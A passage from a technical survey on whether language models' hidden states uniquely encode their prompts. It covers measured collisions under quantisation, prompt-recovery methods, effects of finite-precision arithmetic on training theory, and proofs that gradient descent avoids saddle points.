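They therefore ran a more targeted test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They took the ten prompts with the smallest distances, added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each, and compared the results, again finding no collisions. The paper reports over 343 billion comparisons per model. This matches Gemma, whose vocabulary has about 34 billion pairs of tokens for each of the ten prompts. The same calculation for GPT-2, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, gives only about 12.6 billion comparisons in total.

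Another test used 10,000 prompts, each a different passage followed by the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". All three models predicted "dog" every time, evidently without needing nearly equal last-layer states, since the smallest distance between any two states was 3.494 in Mistral-7B and larger in the other two models.

In the continuation test, the two prompts in a pair differ only in their last token, whose embedding enters the state directly. An earlier token can influence the state only through attention, which may spread its weight over thousands of positions. Qiao and colleagues' bound implies that changing one such token has an effect on the output scores that shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. We should therefore expect the closest pairs to be long prompts that differ in one early token.

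Some pairs of long prompts must be extremely close, simply because there are so many prompts. Suppose that N states all lie within distance R of the origin, and that the smallest distance between any two of them is m. Balls of radius m/2 around the states do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + m/2. Comparing volumes gives

m ≤ 2R/(N^(1/d) − 1).

Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For prompts of 16,384 tokens, which is well within its context limit, N^(1/d) is 128,000⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁰. The two closest states must then be less than 10⁻⁶ apart unless some state has a norm above 10¹⁴. So even in exact arithmetic, the model has pairs of states closer together than the study's collision threshold, although nobody has found such a pair.

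von Strauss also measured how the separation changes with prompt length, using prompts of 16 to 512 tokens. One measure, the co-Lipschitz constant, divides the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. It is meant to capture how little the state can move for each changed token. Because the exact minimum is hard to compute and sensitive to outliers, von Strauss sampled 50,000 pairs and reported the value that only 1 per cent of them fall below.

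This value fell as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models. Von Strauss interprets this to mean that models compress differences between long prompts more strongly. A simpler explanation is that the divisor grows with the length of the prompts, because two unrelated texts differ at almost every position. Between 16 and 512 tokens, the ratio would fall by a factor of about 32 even if the distances between states did not change. The distances between nearest neighbours, relative to the length of the states, did stay fairly stable. To measure the effect of changing one token, we would need pairs of prompts that differ in only one token.

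### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

People often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues tested three models in an 8-bit format (INT8) and a 4-bit format (FP4), which allow at most 256 and 16 different weight values, up to scaling, and found no collisions. They also tested two larger models with 4-bit weights. The smallest last-layer distances were 3.975 in Llama-3.1-70B and 8.759 in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

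According to the paper, rounding the weights "more than doubles" the smallest distance. Its figures support this for all three models with 8-bit weights, but with 4-bit weights the distance grew by a factor of 1.8 in Llama, 1.5 in Mistral and 2.1 in Phi. The baseline is also uncertain, because the paper gives the smallest last-layer distance in the unrounded Llama model as 0.620 in one place and 1.274 in another. Rounding to 8 bits also changes the weights less than rounding to 4 bits, yet it increased the distances more. It is therefore hard to read the increase as a sign that rounding protects the separation between prompts.

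von Strauss left the weights alone and rounded the states. With 8 bits there were no collisions, but with 4 bits there were 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

These results differ because only rounding the states directly merges nearby values. Rounding the weights moves the parameters to a nearby point, where the model still computes its states with many digits. Both states in a pair shift, but nothing pushes them to the same value. The injectivity theorem does not cover the new point, since the rounded weights lie on a grid, which is a null set. A collision is therefore possible, but it would take a coincidence, such as two tokens' embeddings rounding to the same list of numbers. Rounding the states maps every state in a small box to the same value, so any two prompts whose states fall in the same box collide.

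Von Strauss's 4-bit test used large boxes. At each layer, von Strauss found the largest absolute value R of any coordinate in any prompt's state, and divided the range from −R to R into 15 equal steps. If R is 15, each step has length 2, so every coordinate between −1 and 1 becomes zero. One unusually large coordinate can therefore cause most of the others to become zero. Von Strauss notes that a more refined method, such as a separate scale for each coordinate, could reduce this effect.

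We can also work out when rounding the states is certain to be safe. With step length δ, rounding moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, and so moves the whole state by at most √d·δ/2. Two states remain different if each moves by less than half the distance between them. So if the smallest distance is m, there are no collisions as long as

δ < m/√d.

In Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, so the condition holds if R is below about 2m with 8 bits, or about m/8 with 4 bits. Von Strauss reports that the measured distances are consistent with the 8-bit condition, and that the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared. However, the check uses the 1st percentile of the distances from each prompt to its nearest neighbour, rather than the smallest distance. The 1 per cent of prompts below that value have closer neighbours, so the check does not guarantee that 8-bit rounding is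 safe for them.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) cites the injectivity theorem to conclude that any system that caches, quantises (rounds) or transmits internal states is handling a "functionally lossless copy of the user's input". The theorem supports this for states kept at full precision, but the 4-bit collisions show that the claim can fail for rounded states. Whether it does depends on how coarse the rounding is and how close the prompts are.

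### Distinct states and recoverable prompts

If no two prompts have the same state, someone with unlimited computing power could identify a prompt from its state by checking every possible prompt. Several papers have tested how much of the prompt can be recovered in practice.

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the states at all of its positions. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries different tokens until one reproduces that state, then does the same for each later position in turn. It uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It can tolerate errors in the states if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states that different tokens would produce there.

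Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, accept the theorem and test a different search method on the same model. Their method adjusts an embedding freely until the state matches, and only then looks for the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly with standard settings, and 97.5 per cent with a longer search that checked up to 10,000 candidate tokens at each position instead of 2,000. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered every prompt.

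Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. These were search failures rather than collisions, since the wrong tokens produced states that did not match the originals. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery.

Recovering a prompt from the last state alone is much harder. Nikolaou and colleagues note that their theorem makes this possible in principle, but they do not offer an efficient method. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a separate decoder network to reconstruct texts of up to 512 tokens from the last state of a frozen model. The decoder identified about 5.0 per cent of the tokens correctly when the frozen model was a transformer trained to predict the next token, and 4.7 per cent when it was an untrained transformer.

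Badger agrees that different inputs in a finite set almost certainly have different states, but argues that a model has a good memory only if someone can recover the input with a realistic amount of computation. Badger sets this limit at about 96 hours on a V100, an older graphics processor. When Badger applied the method to a transformer trained specifically to reproduce its input, the decoder identified 33.5 per cent of the tokens. So the method can extract far more when a state stores the text in an accessible form, though a better decoder might also recover more from ordinary language models. The injectivity theorem also applies to the untrained transformer, so its states are almost certainly all different, but the decoder could recover very little of the input from them.

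### From zero probability to small probability

Knowing that the parameters' distribution has a density is not enough to show that they are unlikely to be *near* an exceptional set. For a random square matrix, we can calculate the probability of being near a singular matrix exactly. The smallest singular value of a matrix is the smallest factor by which it stretches any vector. It is also the distance to the nearest singular matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the entries.

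If the entries of a large n×n matrix are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, its smallest singular value is below ε/√n with probability close to 1 − e^(−ε−ε²/2), as Edelman showed in 1988. This probability is about ε when ε is small. The probability that such a matrix is exactly singular is zero, but about half of these matrices have a smallest singular value below 0.54/√n.

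For n = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest singular value is typically about 0.0085, which is also the distance to the nearest singular matrix. The Frobenius norm of the matrix is about 4,096, so changing a typical matrix by two parts in a million, in the right direction, makes it singular. The largest singular value is about 2√n, or 128, so the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, is typically about 15,000. Rounding the entries to bf16, a common 16-bit format, moves the matrix hundreds of times farther than the distance to the nearest singular matrix, but the chance that this random movement ends exactly on a singular matrix is negligible.

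This calculation works because we know the distribution of the entries at initialisation. Each training step divides the density by |det(I − ηH(θ))|, so the density rises wherever the step shrinks volumes. In principle, we could follow the density through training and bound the probability of ending in a thin tube around an exceptional set by multiplying the tube's volume by the highest density in it.

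In practice, the bound quickly becomes useless. Suppose each step multiplies distances by 0.9 in 100 directions, where the curvature is 0.1/η, and leaves distances in the other directions unchanged. One step then raises the density by a factor of 0.9⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000, and 1,000 steps raise it by a factor of about 10^4,576. The bound on the probability is informative only if it is below 1, which would require the tube to have a correspondingly tiny volume.

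Trained parameters can have a high probability density and still be far from the exceptional set. Suppose a single parameter θ has loss ½λ(θ − c)², with ηλ = 0.1, and starts from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After 1,000 steps, the distance from θ to c has shrunk by a factor of about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Let the exceptional set be the single point 0. If c = 0, practically every run ends within 10⁻⁴⁴ of the exceptional set, but if c = 1, practically every run ends at a distance of almost exactly 1 from it. The density grows by the same factor in both cases. To distinguish them, we have to know where training leads, which for a large network means measuring the trained model.

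von Strauss did this for a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch, saving copies during training and testing each on the same prompts. Throughout training, all but 1 per cent of the prompts were separated from their nearest neighbour by at least about 0.2 times the average length of a state. This figure varied by about 0.04, with no steady upward or downward trend. The co-Lipschitz constant also stayed near its initial value, at about 0.002. In this model, then, training did not push most prompts closer together. The figure would hardly change if a few pairs came very close to colliding, because it leaves out the closest 1 per cent of prompts.

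## Does the argument survive real training code and finite-precision numbers?

The theorems so far treat parameters as real numbers with unlimited digits. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, so the parameter can take only finitely many values, called *machine-representable numbers*. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 of them, and a 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion. The parameter settings a computer can store therefore form a finite grid, which has measure zero. Every initialisation on a computer picks a point from this grid, so the distribution of initial parameters never has a density. A property that holds almost everywhere could fail at every setting a computer can store.

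A random number generator that starts from a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ initialisations, however many parameters the network has. If the seed is the only source of randomness in a run and is picked uniformly, every event has a probability of either zero or at least 2⁻⁶⁴, about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If that seed is fixed instead, for example at 42, the run isn't random at all.

Rounding can also make a run land exactly on a point that exact gradient descent only approaches. With the loss ½(θ − 1)² and step size 0.9, each step divides the distance between θ and 1 by ten. A run that starts at θ = 0 never reaches 1 in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic its eighth step rounds to exactly 1, because neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Practically every run that starts between 0 and 2 reaches 1 in about eight steps. If the exceptional set is the single point 1, the probability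 of landing on it is zero in exact arithmetic and close to one in 32-bit arithmetic.

No argument about volume can rule this out, but for some exceptional sets we can count grid points instead.

### Wrong derivatives at every machine number

Training code computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each elementary operation in a program. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the software has to return a fixed value there, which is 0 in TensorFlow and PyTorch. This can produce a wrong derivative even for a function without corners. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has slope 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation returns 0 at x = 0.

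For a large class of programs, such errors occur only on a null set of inputs. But Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, construct a program in which this null set contains every machine number. Let M be the set of machine numbers and |M| its size. For each c in M, the program computes

λx + (1/|M| − λ)(ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x)),

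where λ is a constant, and then it adds up the results. The difference between the two ReLUs is x − c, so the sum is x plus a constant and has slope 1. At a machine number x, exactly one term is at its corner. That term contributes λ to the computed slope, and each of the others contributes 1/|M|, for a total of λ + 1 − 1/|M|. This is wrong unless λ = 1/|M|. (The paper gives the computed slope as λ, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.)

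Suppose a toy computer can store only 0 and 1, and λ = −3/2. The function is then x − 2, but the computed slope is −1 at both 0 and 1, so gradient descent would move uphill. The slope would be correct at x = ½, which this computer cannot store.

Automatic differentiation is much more reliable on ordinary networks. Lee and colleagues say a layer has *bias parameters* if it adds a separate adjustable constant to each neuron's input. They prove that if every layer has bias parameters, automatic differentiation returns the true derivative wherever the network is differentiable. If a neuron's input is exactly at a corner of its activation function, changing the neuron's bias moves the input across the corner without affecting the rest of the layer. If the network's output responded to this neuron, the output would have a corner too. So where the network is differentiable, the output's derivative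 with respect to the neuron is zero, and the chain rule multiplies the arbitrary value used as the derivative at the corner by zero.

The network may still have no derivative at some storable settings. If we fix every parameter except one neuron's bias, at most one value of the bias puts the neuron's input on a given corner, so this happens in at most 1 in |M| settings. If the network's neurons have n corners in total, the network is non-differentiable in at most a fraction n/|M| of its settings. For ten million ReLU neurons, this bound is 10⁷/2³², or 0.23 per cent, at 32 bits. At 16 bits it is about 153, which is too large to be useful because a fraction can't exceed 1. Lee and colleagues also construct networks that reach at least half of the bound, so the general bound can't be lowered by more than a factor of two.

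Deciding whether a network is differentiable at a given parameter setting is NP-hard in general, but bias parameters make it easy. With them, the network is non-differentiable exactly when some neuron's input is at a corner of its activation function and automatic differentiation finds a non-zero derivative of the output with respect to that neuron. This check works on a trained network without assumptions about how its parameters arose.

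The bound of n/|M| applies to a single input. For k training examples it is k times as large, so with ten million ReLUs at 32 bits it exceeds 1 at 430 examples. The biases of convolutional layers do not count as bias parameters, because each one feeds several neurons. For ReLU networks made of fully connected or convolutional layers without biases, Lee and colleagues prove that the non-differentiable settings and those with wrong derivatives together make up at most n/|M| of all settings. Their results may not apply to networks where a residual connection bypasses a ReLU.

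The bound also weights all storable settings equally, but random initialisation does not. About half of all 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between −1 and 1, and the rest extend to about ±10³⁸. If the program draws each bias independently of the other parameters, and no value has a probability above q, then a network with n ReLUs has a probability of at most nq of starting on a corner for each input. If the program chooses each bias from 2²⁴ equally likely values, the bound for ten million ReLUs is about 60 per cent. If it starts every bias at zero, q is 1 and the bound is useless.

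Counting also works for exceptional sets defined by a polynomial. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a non-zero polynomial of degree D is zero with probability at most D/|M| if each variable is drawn independently and uniformly from |M| values. The determinant of a 4,096×4,096 matrix has degree 4,096, so with 2³² possible values per entry, at most about one such matrix in a million is exactly singular. No such bound holds for analytic functions in general. For example, sin(πx) is zero at every integer, even though its zeros are a null set in the real numbers. The distance between two prompts' states in a transformer involves exponentials, so the lemma does not extend the injectivity theorem to machine numbers.

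### Rounding inside the calculation

Lee and colleagues assume that the computer stores parameters as machine numbers but calculates with them exactly. Rounding during the calculation makes hitting a corner much more likely. Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, computed the gradients of several ReLU networks twice, setting ReLU's derivative at zero to 0 and then to 1. In exact arithmetic the two gradients agree for almost all parameters. At 64 bits they agreed in every case tested. At 32 bits they differed about half the time, and at 16 bits they always differed.

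A rough calculation explains this pattern. Suppose a ReLU's input is typically around 1 in size, and 32-bit rounding puts it on a grid with a spacing of 10⁻⁷. The input is then exactly zero about once in ten million evaluations. A network with a million ReLU evaluations per image performs 128 million on a batch of 128 images, so about a dozen of the inputs are exactly zero. At 16 bits the spacing is about 10⁻³, so every image produces many zeros. At 64 bits it is about 10⁻¹⁶, so a zero is extremely unlikely.

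Different gradients do not necessarily lead to different results. When Bertoin and colleagues compared training runs that used different values for the derivative at zero, the gap between the runs' parameters jumped at iteration 65. They originally reported that the choice significantly affected learning, and that 0 worked best with plain stochastic gradient descent. But according to *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024), their 2023 erratum said the effect on learning was considerably weaker.

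Boustany ran similar tests on max-pooling, an operation in image networks that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. If several values tie, the software can assign the whole derivative to the first of them or divide it equally among them. In exact arithmetic this choice changes the gradient only on a null set of parameters. In 1,000 32-bit trials with a small network on images of handwritten digits, the two rules never gave identical gradients. In 98.78 per cent of cases the difference was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, close to the limit of 32-bit precision. In the other 1.22 per cent it was much larger, typically around 10⁻³.

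The tiny differences can appear even where the choice of how to divide the derivative among tied values makes no difference in exact arithmetic. Ties are common in plain areas of an image, where neighbouring pixels have the same value. The tied values change together as the weights change, so any way of dividing the derivative gives the same total. But splitting it into four quarters changes the order in which the computer adds the numbers, and rounding can then make the results differ slightly.

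With a larger network, VGG11, Boustany counted only differences above a threshold meant to exclude such rounding noise. These differences appeared in every batch at 16 bits, in 46.67 per cent of batches at 32 bits, and in none at 64 bits. At 32 bits they appeared more often in larger batches, as expected if each additional image is another chance of a tie.

To see whether this matters for training, Boustany scaled the difference between the two rules by a factor β. At 32 bits, values of β up to 1,000 made little difference to test accuracy, but at 10,000 training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Ordinary software corresponds to β = 0 or 1, so the choice of rule at a tie probably has little effect on how well these networks learn. The experiments did not examine whether the final parameters lie in any particular exceptional set.

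At 16 bits, rounding can also erase an update. In the bf16 format, the closest number below 1 is about 0.996, so subtracting 0.001 from a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Training code therefore commonly keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates and rounds them to 16 bits for the rest of the calculation. In either format, a training step can turn several different stored values into the same value. A deterministic step cannot turn one stored setting into two, so the number of possible settings can shrink during training but never grow.

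### Why some prompts must collide

According to the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, a model in exact arithmetic almost surely gives every prompt a different state. On a computer, some prompts must share a state whatever the weights are. The state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. If the computer stores each of them in 16 bits, the state takes 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2^65,536 different states. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so choosing one token takes about 16.97 bits. A sequence of 3,863 tokens takes about 65,550 bits, so there are more prompts of this length than states, and at least two of them must have the same state.

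Storing the states in 32 bits raises the required length only to 7,725 tokens. With 16-bit states and prompts of 16,384 tokens, there are on average more than 2^212,000 prompts per state.

These collisions are still very hard to find by chance. If the model spread its prompts evenly over all 2^65,536 states, as a good hash function would, any two prompts would collide with probability 2^−65,536, and a good chance of finding a collision would require trying about 2^32,768 prompts. Real states are less evenly spread, but even if they varied only as much as a random 200-bit string, the search would take about 2^100 prompts, or roughly 10^30.

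Almost all the prompts in the count are also random token strings that nobody would write. If ordinary text carries about 4 bits per token, there are about 2^15,500 ordinary texts of 3,863 tokens, far fewer than the number of possible states. The counting argument would then guarantee a collision between two ordinary texts only once they are about 16,400 tokens long.

The comparison with a hash function fails for nearly identical prompts, because a hash function scatters similar inputs while a transformer tends to give them similar states. Neighbouring bf16 numbers differ by 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, so rounding can erase the difference between two states if it is small enough in every coordinate. Collisions are therefore most likely between prompts with the closest states, which we expect to be long prompts that differ in one early token. Coarser rounding makes collisions easier to find, as in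 von Strauss's test with 4-bit states.

### Starting values without a density

Some features of real training code would break the argument even on a computer with unlimited precision. Many programs start all biases at exactly zero, and layer normalisation, the rescaling step in most transformers, normally starts with all its multipliers at 1. The joint distribution of the initial parameters then has no density, so the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which assumes one, does not directly apply.

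If the loss is analytic, we can repair the argument by finding one draw of the weights from which training ends outside the exceptional set, as in the earlier case of zero biases. We treat the step size η as a variable, as we did for momentum. For two prompts and a fixed sequence of batches, let D be the squared distance between the prompts' states after training. D is an analytic function of η and the randomly drawn weights. At η = 0 the parameters don't move, so D is the squared distance at initialisation. If at least one draw gives the prompts different states at initialisation, then for that draw D is zero for only countably many values of η. For every other η, D is nonzero at that draw and, because D is analytic in the weights, at almost every other draw too.

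The argument excludes only countably many step sizes, because there are finitely many pairs of prompts and countably many batch sequences of any length. It still requires a draw that separates each pair when the biases are zero. This condition should be easy to meet, because the injectivity proof separates the prompts using the embeddings, position vectors and attention weights, which all normally start at random values.

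The same reasoning covers LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning a trained model. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. A starts at random values and B at zero, so a step size of η = 0 gives the original model. If the original model gives two prompts different states, then for all but countably many step sizes, the fine-tuned model does too, for almost every A. However, BA always has low rank, so W + BA always lies in the same null set in the space of all matrices. If a property fails on that whole null set, it fails for every A and every step size.

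Identical neurons are a more serious problem. Like the equal weights in the two-weight network, two neurons in a layer that start with the same incoming and outgoing weights stay identical throughout training. The difference between them is zero at every step size, including η = 0, so the repair fails. The trained network then lies in the exceptional set of networks that could compute the same function with one fewer neuron. The usual remedy is to draw each neuron's initial weights independently. In exact arithmetic, the probability that two neurons start with the same weights is then zero.

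### Operations that produce exact coincidences

von Strauss describes injectivity under projection, aggressive clipping and discrete quantisation in the optimiser as an open problem. We can repair the argument for some of these operations in exact arithmetic, but others have a positive probability of putting parameters on a null set.

*Soft-thresholding* is a standard way to train with an L1 penalty, which adds μ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. After each gradient step on the original loss, it sets every weight within ημ of zero to exactly zero and moves the others towards zero by ημ. If a weight has a standard Gaussian distribution after the gradient step and ημ = 0.1, it becomes exactly zero with probability about 8 per cent.

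Whether a weight reaches exactly zero depends on the training algorithm as well as the loss. With the same L1 penalty, plain gradient descent moves a positive weight down by ημ and a negative one up by ημ, in addition to the step on the original loss. If the original loss has zero gradient and ημ = 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.03 alternates between 0.03 and −0.07 and never equals zero.

With soft-thresholding, each step moves a weight up, moves it down or sets it to zero, so a run of T steps has finitely many possible patterns of these moves. For a given pattern and an analytic loss, the final parameters are an analytic function of the initial ones. Suppose the exceptional set is where some analytic function q is zero. For each pattern, q at the final parameters is zero for every start or for almost none. If the formula for a pattern gives a non-zero q at a single start, that pattern has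 probability zero of ending in the exceptional set. But for some patterns and exceptional sets there is no such start. For example, if the last step sets both incoming weights of a neuron to zero, the neuron's output no longer depends on its input, whatever the other weights are.

*Pruning* sets a chosen share of the weights to zero after training, usually the smallest ones. There are finitely many choices of which weights to remove. If the trained parameters have a density, then for each choice that has positive probability, the surviving weights have a density in their own smaller space. We can therefore treat the pruned network as a smaller architecture and check whether the property holds generically there. It may fail, for example, if pruning removes every entry of two tokens' embeddings, because both embeddings become zero and the tokens collide. This happens with positive probability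 under a Gaussian law, though the probability is usually tiny when the embeddings are long. If training continues with the removed weights held at zero, it is ordinary gradient descent in the smaller space.

*Projection* moves the parameters back to an allowed set after each step. For example, some programs rescale a weight vector to length 1, which puts it on a sphere, a null set in the full space. We can repair the argument by replacing volume with area on the sphere. Each update maps the sphere to itself and, at η = 0, leaves every point where it is. With an analytic loss, the Jacobian determinant argument then works for all but countably many step sizes. If the program rescales only vectors longer than 1, some probability remains inside the sphere and the rest lies on it, so we have to check the property in both places.

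*Weight clipping* replaces any weight below −c with −c and any weight above c with c. If two weights are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution and c = 1, each has about a 16 per cent chance of being clipped to −1 and the same chance of being clipped to 1. There is about a 5 per cent chance that both are clipped to the same value and become exactly equal. A property that requires unequal weights can therefore fail with positive probability, and, as with soft-thresholding, we have to check each pattern of clipped weights separately.

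*Gradient clipping* is much less harmful, although the two have similar names. When the length of the gradient exceeds a limit c, the program shortens it to c without changing its direction. In that region, the step is

θ → θ − ηc∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.

At each point, the Jacobian determinant of this map is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so, as with ordinary gradient descent, only finitely many step sizes can make it zero throughout a connected region. If the loss is analytic, the boundary between clipped and unclipped steps has measure zero, unless the gradient has length c everywhere, in which case clipping changes nothing. The step is therefore non-singular for all but countably many η.

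### Weight tying

Many language models use one matrix both to turn tokens into embeddings and to turn the final state into scores for the next token. This practice, called *weight tying*, gives the model a smaller parameter space from the start, whereas the operations above move parameters during training. In the larger space, where the two matrices can differ, the tied settings form a null set, so a theorem about almost all untied models might fail for every tied one. We have to prove the result again in the smaller space.

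The proof of the injectivity theorem extends easily to models in which the output matrix U is also the embedding matrix. Near the all-zero setting used in the proof for one training step, the scores depend, to second order, only on Uβ, the product of the output matrix and the final layer's additive constants. Sharing U with the embeddings adds only third-order terms, so the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are the same and the determinant is still positive for every step size between 0 and 1. The part of the proof that separates two prompts still works because the internal state is computed before the output matrix is applied, and different tokens can still be given different embeddings.

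Nikolaou and colleagues mention tying parameters and quantisation as deliberate choices that can create collisions. Giving two tokens the same embedding creates a collision, but sharing a matrix between input and output does not. GPT-2 shares its matrix this way, and their tests on it found no collisions.

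## Does gradient descent also avoid saddle points and unstable minima in the long run?

A training run that converges usually approaches its limit without reaching it in finitely many steps. The argument for finite runs therefore does not cover the limit, which can be the same for every starting point, as we saw with the loss ½λθ².

If gradient descent on a smooth loss converges, its limit is a *critical point*, a point where the gradient is zero. Critical points usually form a null set. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², they are the origin and the curve of perfect solutions, ab = 1. Since every convergent run has its limit in this null set, the question is which parts of the set attract a positive volume of starting points.

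The origin is a saddle point, because the loss falls as we move away from it along the line a = b and rises along the line a = −b. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is also a *strict saddle*, which is a critical point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle.

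### Why almost no start leads to a strict saddle

The simplest example is the loss ½x² − ½y². With step size η = 0.1, each step sends (x, y) to (0.9x, 1.1y), so a run converges to the saddle at the origin only if y starts at exactly zero. For other losses, the starting points that lead to a saddle may form a curved surface, and some may lie far from the saddle. The proof also covers these cases.

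1. Lee and colleagues assume that no curvature of the loss exceeds some constant L in absolute value, and that η is below 1/L. This makes every factor 1 − ηλᵢ positive, so the step is non-singular.
2. Close to the saddle, this factor is above 1 in any direction with negative curvature, so small distances grow in that direction. The centre-stable manifold theorem, a standard result about dynamical systems, provides a ball B around the saddle and a smooth surface W through it, such that any run that stays in B forever lies on W. The dimension of W is the number of directions in which the factor is at most 1. A strict saddle has at least one direction with a larger factor, so W has fewer dimensions than the whole space and is null.
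3. A run that converges to the saddle must stay in B from some step T onwards. The parameters at step T therefore lie on W, and the starting point lies in the preimage of W under T steps.
4. Taking the union of these preimages over all whole numbers T gives a countable union of null sets, which is null.

In the two-weight network, W is part of the line a = −b. Some preimages of W are far from this line. With η = 0.1, a step multiplies a + b by 1.1 − 0.1ab, which is zero when ab = 11. A run that starts at a = 4, b = 2.75 therefore moves in one step to a = 1.25, b = −1.25, then stays on the line and converges to the saddle. The 2016 theorem does not cover this network because the curvature of its loss is unbounded, but the preimages still have zero area.

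If the curvatures at a minimum are small enough, no factor exceeds 1 in absolute value, so W fills the whole ball and the proof excludes nothing.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a run converges. For an analytic loss, Lee and colleagues use the Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat the loss can be near a critical point. The inequality implies that a run staying in a bounded region travels a finite total distance and so converges. If all the saddles are strict and there are only countably many, the limit is a local minimum with probability one.

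### Removing the assumptions

Neural networks have many symmetries, which can produce whole curves or surfaces of saddles. The 2016 proof covers only countably many saddles, so a proof for these networks needs a further argument.

Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, surround every saddle with the ball from step 2. By Lindelöf's lemma, countably many of these balls cover all the saddles. The surface W in each ball contains every run that stays in the ball, including runs that converge to a different saddle there, so countably many surfaces account for all the saddles.

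One of their examples is the loss 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z, which has a line of saddles at the points (½, w, 1 − w). With a small step size, gradient descent converges to each of these saddles from a line of starting points. There are uncountably many such lines, but together they fill only the plane y + z − 1 = √2(x − ½), which has zero volume.

Panageas and Piliouras also replaced the limit on curvature everywhere with a limit only inside a convex open region that gradient descent never leaves. For example, the curvature of the loss ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² has no upper limit, but it is at most 11 inside the rectangle with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2 and 2. Gradient descent with η = 1/12 never leaves this rectangle if it starts inside, so it avoids the saddle at the origin from almost every starting point there.

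Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, extended the result to any smooth training step whose Jacobian determinant is never zero. A point that the step leaves unchanged is called unstable if the Jacobian there has an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value. Training converges to unstable points only from a null set of starting points. The theorem covers several other methods, including block coordinate descent, which updates one group of parameters at a time. It assumes that every step applies the same map, so it does not cover training on changing minibatches.

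These proofs need small step sizes only to make the step non-singular and invertible near the saddle. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved in 2025 that the step is non-singular for almost all step sizes, so saddle avoidance extends to larger steps and to networks with ReLU neurons. They add that one must also show that the saddles form a null set. This is automatic where the centre-stable manifold theorem applies, because a run that starts at a saddle stays there, so the saddle lies on one of the surfaces.

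The argument still has a gap for ReLU networks. The manifold theorem requires a smooth step near the saddle, but the gradient of a ReLU network's loss can jump at a corner. We could ignore the corners for finite runs because they form a null set, but the limit of an infinite run may lie on one.

*Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) studies Armijo backtracking, which tries a large step and then shortens it until the loss falls by enough. The step size therefore depends on the parameters, and a step chosen this way can move them onto a null set, as we saw with the axes of the two-weight network. The paper proves that a modified version of backtracking still avoids strict saddles from almost every start, for a generic initial step size of any magnitude and without assuming a limit on curvature.

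### How long the escape can take

With the loss ½x² − ½y² and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the line y = 0 by 1.1. Reaching |y| = 1 takes about 145 steps from a distance of 10⁻⁶ and about 290 steps from 10⁻¹². If the initial y is uniform between −1 and 1, the probability of starting within 10⁻⁶ of the line is one in a million. Long delays at this saddle are therefore rare.

Earlier training can make them common, however, by bringing runs from most starting points close to the surface that leads to a saddle. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the run first descends a long slope, where each step halves y. It then reaches a saddle, where each step multiplies y by 1.5. Each step on the slope therefore adds about 1.7 steps to the time needed to leave the saddle.

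Their main result uses a loss with d parameters and a sequence of d saddles. Gradient descent leaves each saddle along a different coordinate, while the coordinates along which it will leave later saddles keep shrinking. Suppose the loss near the first saddle is −γx₁² + Lx₂², where L is now a constant larger than γ, and the run must leave the next saddle along x₂. By the time it leaves the first saddle, x₂ is so small that leaving the next one takes at least (L + γ)/γ times as long.

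With the constants in their proof, L = e and γ = 1, this factor is about 3.7. Passing ten saddles then takes more than 130,000 steps, and passing twenty takes more than 60 billion. This delay occurs with probability one when the starting point is drawn uniformly from a cube. So gradient descent can avoid every saddle in the limit and still be near one at the end of any practical run. Zuo (2020) reports in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* that an exponential delay is possible even with two parameters.

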